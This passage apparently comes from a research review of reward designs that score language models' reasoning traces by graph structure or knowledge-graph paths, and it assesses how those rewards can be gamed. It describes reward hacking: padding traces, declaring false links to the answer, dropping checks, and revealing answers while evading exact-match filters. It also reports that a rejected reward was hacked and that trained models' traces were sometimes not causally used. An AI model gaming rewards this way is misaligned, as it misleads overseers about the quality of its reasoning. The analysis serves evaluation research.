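In *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, the model can raise its score without changing its reasoning, because it declares the links between steps itself. Suppose it adds a fifth step to the refrigerator trace, "The clinic has a blue door", and links it to nothing. The graph then has two components, so the component score is 1/2, and the share of steps that lead to the answer is 4/5. If the model lists the new step as a parent of the conclusion, both scores rise to 1. When the researchers prepare the supervised training data, a language model checks whether parents and children fit together, but the rewards include no such check.

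Empty linking sentences can also raise the score. In one of the paper's own examples, a problem about number bases, one step is only a remark that enumeration worked on similar problems and can be used again. It counts as useful because it is on a path to the answer. A later step that checks one of the results by division counts as wasted, because it isn't listed as a parent of the final answer. Training on these scores could therefore teach a model to write fewer checks, or at least to link every check to the answer even when the answer doesn't depend on it.

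Kansal and Jha give the clearest report of reward hacking, from a reward they tried and rejected. Their "thinking quality" score gave 50% for writing more than 20 characters, 30% for words such as "first", "then" and "therefore", and 20% for numbered lists. They say it made traces easier to read at first but often led to reward hacking and ineffective reasoning. They don't report accuracy for this reward alone. The combination of four rewards that scored 55.21% included both this score and path alignment, so path alignment did not prevent the collapse.

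### Defences

*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* requires at least two matches to prevent trivial ones and penalizes repetition to discourage reward hacking. Neither would stop a short list of names from earning a reward. The cap of 1.5 has no effect because the formula can't exceed 1.5 (1.2 + 0.3).

The penalty for wrong answers is a stronger defence, but a wrong answer can still outscore a right one. A wrong answer whose trace names every entity earns −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, while a right answer whose trace names none earns 0.1. This case is extreme. If both traces contain at least two matching words, the wrong answer can score higher only if its coverage exceeds the right answer's by more than 0.92, which is practically impossible. However, the penalty doesn't affect which response scores higher when both answers are right or both are wrong. Kansal and Jha generate only two responses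 per question, so in those cases the one whose trace mentions more of the expected names scores higher.

Clipping, the safeguard in *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, separates right answers from wrong ones. If p is the share of responses in the group that are right, g is a response's graph score, and ḡ is the average graph score among responses of the same kind, the advantage is

A = (1 − p) + max(0, g − ḡ) for a right answer, and
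A = −p + min(0, g − ḡ) for a wrong answer.

Suppose two responses are right and two are wrong, and in each pair one graph scores 0.9 and the other 0.5. The right answers get advantages of 0.7 and 0.5, and the wrong ones get −0.5 and −0.7. Clipping ensures that a wrong answer never gets a higher advantage than a right one, however well-formed its graph is. But among the right answers, the one with the higher graph score still gets a larger advantage, even if the links in its graph are false.

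MedCEG relies mainly on the large weight for correct answers. It also uses a small penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model, which may discourage very unnatural traces.

The papers test few of these attacks. Kansal and Jha shuffled the incorrect answer options and found that accuracy fell only slightly, from 83.62% to 82.45%. This is evidence that the model doesn't depend on the order of the options, but it doesn't test the path reward. Answers got worse without clipping, but that comparison doesn't show whether the model had learned to declare false links. None of the three papers reports scoring deliberately padded traces or measuring whether padding increased during training.

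### Better-rated traces

Mu and colleagues had three language models rate the reasoning behind 2,000 correct answers from each of five medical models. The judges gave 0 to 2 points for each of five criteria, including logical coherence and factual accuracy. MedCEG averaged 8.64 out of 10, and the best of the other models, MedReason-8B, averaged 7.89.

The ratings suggest that a model can give good answers without producing good traces. AlphaMed-8B, trained only on whether its answers were correct, matched MedCEG's 75.41% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but scored only 0.98 out of 2 for logical coherence. In one trace, which a human expert gave 0 for coherence, the model named the diagnosis before analysing the evidence and then repeated it at the end. MedCEG's graph scores would not directly detect this fault, because they ignore sentence order.

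Human experts also rated 100 traces from each model, and the judges' scores were within half a point of theirs in 73.6% of cases. That is a fairly loose standard if it applies to single criteria, where half a point is a quarter of the scale. MedCEG's lead over MedReason-8B is only 0.15 points per criterion. Averaging over 2,000 traces can make such a small difference reliable, but only if the judges don't share a preference for MedCEG's style. They might, since the appendix names Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, and that model wrote the explanations behind MedCEG's training data. (The main text names GPT-5 instead.)

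A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't include the version of MedCEG with only supervised training. The high ratings could therefore come from imitating well-organised explanations rather than from the graph reward. A better test would compare two versions that differ only in the graph reward, using the same questions and experts who don't know which version produced each trace.

Ratings can also rise after training that doesn't use graphs. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) had several language models rate a model's traces on 100 questions before and after such training. The average ratings for factuality, validity, coherence and usefulness all went up. The paper notes that such ratings can't replace human experts.

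### Sounder reasoning

A right answer and a high path score don't guarantee sound reasoning. One of Kansal and Jha's sample traces is about a 17-year-old cancer patient who may need drugs to build muscle. The model correctly chose the risk of harm to a fetus as the main consideration, but wrote that the patient was "not yet of childbearing age", which is false and undermines its argument.

The reference path for this question has a different problem, because it includes two concepts that the argument doesn't need. It goes through brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide, another cancer drug, before reaching pregnancy and the muscle-building drug oxandrolone. The trace doesn't mention brain tumours or hydroxycarbamide. If this question had been used in training, the reward would have encouraged the model to add them.

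More coherent steps do not guarantee a valid solution, according to *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025). The paper studied models trained on correct answers and used language models to classify the errors in their solutions to grade-school word problems. Training made the steps more coherent, especially on problems that the model had newly learned to solve.

Another question is whether the trained model uses its trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using a small Qwen model trained separately on each of 40 tasks and rewarded only for correct answers. They tested *causal importance* by cutting the trace short at each point and measuring how much this changed the probability of the model's answer. They tested *sufficiency* by removing the answer from the trace and checking whether a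 second model reading the trace gave the same answer with and without the question.

Training generally improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well or better. This suggests that the model had learned to solve those tasks without relying on its written reasoning.

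When Yu and colleagues then added both measures to the reward, scores on both improved, and accuracy was about the same as with the original reward. This is encouraging, but neither measure tests whether an argument is sound. If a trace listed the vaccine's limit as 8 °C when the limit in the leaflet was 20 °C, the second model could still conclude from it that batch 7 had spoiled, and the trace would count as sufficient. A model may also be able to game these rewards. The program removes only exact matches of the answer, so a trace containing "the batch must be thrown away" could reveal the answer without giving any reasons.
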